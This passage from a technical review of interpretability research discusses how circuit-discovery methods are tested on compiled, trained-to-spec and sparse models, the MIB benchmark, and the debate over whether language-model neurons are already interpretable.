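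A similar experiment would help compare slices for different wordings. The researcher first checks that the slices for two templates differ more than slices from two samples of the same template. The researcher then removes the edges found only in the first template's slice, measures the damage on prompts from both templates, and repeats this for the second template's slice. If each removal mainly damages the template whose slice contained those edges, the model probably uses different parts for the two templates. If a removal damages both, the model uses those edges on both templates, and one search missed them. Rai and colleagues' transfer test can't distinguish these cases because it runs each slice with the rest of the model ablated. The slices for the first and eighth objects would be a good place to start, since the experiment could show whether the model has separate mechanisms for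 those positions or one mechanism that each search found only in part.

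## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

When two searches find different subgraphs in a language model, researchers have no known correct answer to compare them with. They have therefore built models whose mechanism they know, or whose parts are easy to interpret, and tested their methods on those. These tests can expose faults that a high faithfulness score might hide, but a method that passes them may still fail on an ordinary model.

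### Building the answer into the model

The most direct approach is to write the mechanism as a program. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. The tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used was made this way. It tracks the proportion of "x" in a string, so for "xacx" it gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. One component turns each character into 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and a head then averages these numbers by attending equally to every character so far.

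Compiled weights don't look much like the weights of a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to implement a chosen algorithm. During training, they swap a component's value between two inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. They also swap the values of components that should have no role, and penalise any change in the output. The weights come from gradient descent, as in an ordinary model, but the researchers know which components do what.

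Even when a model's mechanism is known, the correct subgraph can depend on the kind of ablation. For example, one edge of the "x" program belongs in the subgraph under some kinds of ablation but not others.

These models are also a poor test of whether a method finds backups. A compiled program has only one route to its answer unless the programmer writes a second one, and InterpBench's training penalises any influence from outside the chosen mechanism. A search that always misses backups could therefore get a perfect result. A more informative test would be to compile a program that computes the same quantity twice, or one that computes a wrong answer and then suppresses it, and see which methods find all the parts.

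### Six circuits under statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied the same tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. One compiled circuit computes the proportion of "x" and the other reverses a sequence. Of the other four, the indirect object and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the induction and Python documentation circuits come from much smaller transformers.

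Ideally, a circuit would preserve the model's performance, contain everything the model needs for the task, and have no redundant edges. Shi and colleagues turn each ideal into a hypothesis that data could reject.

**Equivalence.** On each prompt, they subtract the model's task score from the circuit's to get a difference $\Delta$. If the two are equally good, each should do better about half the time:

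$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit must score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores far below it on half the prompts and far above it on the rest passes.

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the damaged model's score with the intact model's on the same prompts. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two scores should be statistically independent. The test measures how strongly they depend on each other, then repeats the measurement many times with the pairs shuffled. It rejects independence if the real pairs show more dependence than nearly all the shuffled ones. This is stricter than requiring performance to collapse, since a badly damaged model may still do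 slightly better on prompts where the intact model scores well.

The minimality test checks whether each edge in the circuit is necessary. Removing almost any edge changes the output a little, so the researchers need to know how much removing an irrelevant edge would change it. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the average change in the task score. Repeating this gives a distribution for edges that presumably don't matter. An edge of the original circuit counts as necessary if removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of those edges does. Testing many edges would produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers require stronger evidence against each edge when they test more.

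The two compiled circuits behaved as the ideals predict. The table gives the results for the other four.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | fails | passes | passes |
| Python documentation | fails | fails | passes |
| Indirect object | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | fails | fails | fails |

The gap may come partly from the models and not only from how researchers found the circuits. The compiled circuits, the induction circuit and the documentation circuit all belong to models smaller than GPT-2 small, while both circuits that fail every test belong to GPT-2 small itself. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means that the data didn't reject the ideal. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

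#### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit that fails a strict test can still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also compared each one with 100 random circuits of various sizes. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can be huge and still lack something essential. If a random circuit kept each edge with a probability of 0.9, it would contain all of a particular 100-edge circuit only about 0.003% of the time. Shi and colleagues make a better comparison by calculating how often a random circuit contains the whole published one. If the published circuit is right, random circuits should match its faithfulness about that often. The induction circuit came closer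 to this ideal than the documentation circuit, although the two had looked similar before.

They then removed each circuit from the model. This did more damage than removing random edges from outside the circuit, which is evidence that the circuits contain parts that matter. But removing a random circuit of the same size from anywhere in the model was sometimes just as harmful. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit by patching in values from another prompt did more damage than removing the entire model the same way.

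The four-component model, $y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$, shows how this is possible. Switching everything off lowers the output from 4 to 0. Switching off only A, B and D lowers it to −3, because C still promotes a wrong answer. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the full explanation, since the effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

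Their last experiment deleted edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. Deleting about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the indirect object circuit had little effect on faithfulness. Researchers had often judged the search methods by how well they recovered these circuits, which would have penalized a method for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge.

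### A benchmark for search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) published *MIB*, a benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for locating the variables of a known algorithm. The circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It scores a method over a range of circuit sizes, which avoids the reversals that a single threshold can cause. With $f(k)$ as the faithfulness score of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model, the two main measures are

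$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CMD (circuit-model distance) is a better measure of whether a circuit behaves like the model than CPR (circuit performance ratio), because CMD penalises any difference from the model, while CPR rewards high performance. If a method's circuits score 0.8 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.2 over the rest, CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model's performance, but CMD is 0.2, where 0 is best.

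Only one of the benchmark's models, an InterpBench model that identifies indirect objects, has a known circuit. For that model, the benchmark measures how reliably a method ranks edges in the circuit above other edges. The rest of the track relies on the faithfulness score and has the same limits, so a method can rank first there without finding backup components.

When the benchmark came out, methods that learn a mask and gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG did best on the circuit track. Participants in a shared task later in 2025 improved on those results, partly by combining several methods.

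### Models trained to be sparse

In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss.

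One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which the model uses to choose the closing mark.

The sparse models are easier to read, but they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same capability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Smaller circuits don't necessarily mean that each task has its own mechanism. In Wu and colleagues' tests on such sparse models, greater sparsity made slices for different tasks overlap more.

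*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its main model has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, but at each position only the eight most active neurons in a layer can pass on a value. The training data is TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

Another language model tested readability by describing a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then using the description to tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons gave 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model needed only one-eighth as many MLP neurons to reach that loss.

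#### Eleven neurons for "eat"

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it worked well enough. Eleven neurons gave 95% of the original probability with all others set to zero. Some respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or named characters, and later ones promote "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

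They repeated the search on 15 further examples. In 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%, and the median size was 12.

These circuits are very small, but comparing them with the model's 40,960 MLP neurons makes them seem smaller than they are. At most 40 of those neurons are active at any position. If each word of Jack's sentence is one token, the sentence produces at most 400 activations, so it is fairer to compare the 11 neurons with a few hundred. The test also leaves all the attention heads running, so the 11 neurons don't explain how information moves between words.

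Removing the 11 neurons from the full model leaves "eat" with 20% of its original probability, so the remaining neurons still support the answer to some extent, even in a model designed to be easy to read. Because nobody chose this mechanism in advance, the evidence for the circuit is the same kind as for GPT-2 small, and the circuit needs the same tests for backups and suppression.

#### Known parts as a test of transcoders

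The sparse model does have known individual parts that can be used to check results. Each layer's MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron, and a transcoder is meant to recover this kind of sum. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the third layer with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They compared it with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the MLP's output from the output itself, without using the MLP's input.

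The transcoder reproduced the output with a normalised error of only 1%. The cosine similarity between each true vector and the most similar one the transcoder had learned averaged 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

This supports using transcoders over sparse autoencoders, but it also raises a concern about the fifth view. Even with settings that researchers could never know for an ordinary model, the transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly while many of its parts differed substantially from the real ones. The hand-built toy networks had shown that this can happen, and it also happened in this model, which was trained on text.

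### How much carries over to ordinary models

A failure on a model with a known mechanism is probably better evidence of how a method will perform on other models than a success is. If a method can't recover the parts of a five-layer model with eight active neurons per layer, there is little reason to trust it more on a larger and denser one. A success, however, might depend on the properties that make the small model easy to check.

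Korznikov and colleagues tested part of this by training an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one with far fewer neurons. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. A readable explanation of the sparse model's neurons would therefore not apply to neurons in the dense version, even though the two models compute nearly the same thing.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary neurons may be useful parts for a slice even without special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits made from MLP neurons in ordinary language models are about as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and that around 100 neurons can form a working circuit. In *MIB*'s track for locating variables, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own units. These results don't show how readable the neurons are.

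### The claim that neurons are readable already

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of them are. He presents this as a working hypothesis. It contradicts the usual view, which he helped establish, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have fewer neurons than concepts. This packing is called superposition.

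Cammarata's oldest evidence concerns InceptionV1, an image model from 2014 with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. If superposition had made the neurons hard to interpret, a better architecture of the same size shouldn't have helped this much.

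For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that develop new functions related to their earlier ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

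The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges, including how many weak activations the researchers examine and what they count as one thing. Counting poles also makes the figure harder to interpret, because a neuron with a different function at each pole would count as two clean poles.

An earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that a jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer because the model is the same, though the tools and probably the criteria had changed.

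#### The companion study

Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) followed in November with more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tracing what activated each neuron and what later neurons did with its output showed that most neurons had only one causal role, or one that mattered far more than the others. But some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

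They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The 73% result is more convincing, because distinguishing text on a neuron's usual topic from random text may not be hard.

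#### Reservations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. This objection is hard to dismiss because someone with enough imagination can find a common theme in many unrelated things. A description therefore needs to predict cases its writer hadn't seen. The companion study's tests partly answer the objection.

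Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The choice of test text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most useful where a model behaves unexpectedly. A description that works on ordinary documents may not cover these cases.

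Some researchers still hold the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, treats neurons as contributing to several features at once, in ways that depend on context. Small models, such as the one it studies or the dense models that Korznikov and colleagues tested, may simply have less readable neurons than large ones. Cammarata expects this because he thinks larger models learn narrower neurons.

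#### What it would change about a slice

If the claim holds, researchers have a good reason to build slices of large models from neurons rather than transcoder features. They wouldn't need a second network, so they would avoid its reconstruction errors, memorised shortcuts and skipped steps. The evidence already justifies trying neurons first, although researchers should still check each neuron's description on the prompts they are studying.

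The claim only concerns neurons in MLP layers, so attention would remain a problem. The indirect object circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and readable neurons wouldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

If removing weak activations raises average loss only slightly, they rarely matter much on typical text, but they could still determine a particular prediction. Many weak effects can also cancel each other, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' example of unused circuits, so removing only some of them could do more damage than removing them all.

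Even if researchers knew what every neuron meant, they would still have to choose which ones belong in the slice. In the four-component model, we know exactly what A, B, C and D do, yet {A}, {A, B} and {A, D} each pass a different test. Nanda makes a related point in the Hindustan Times article, that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a harmful plan in combination with others.
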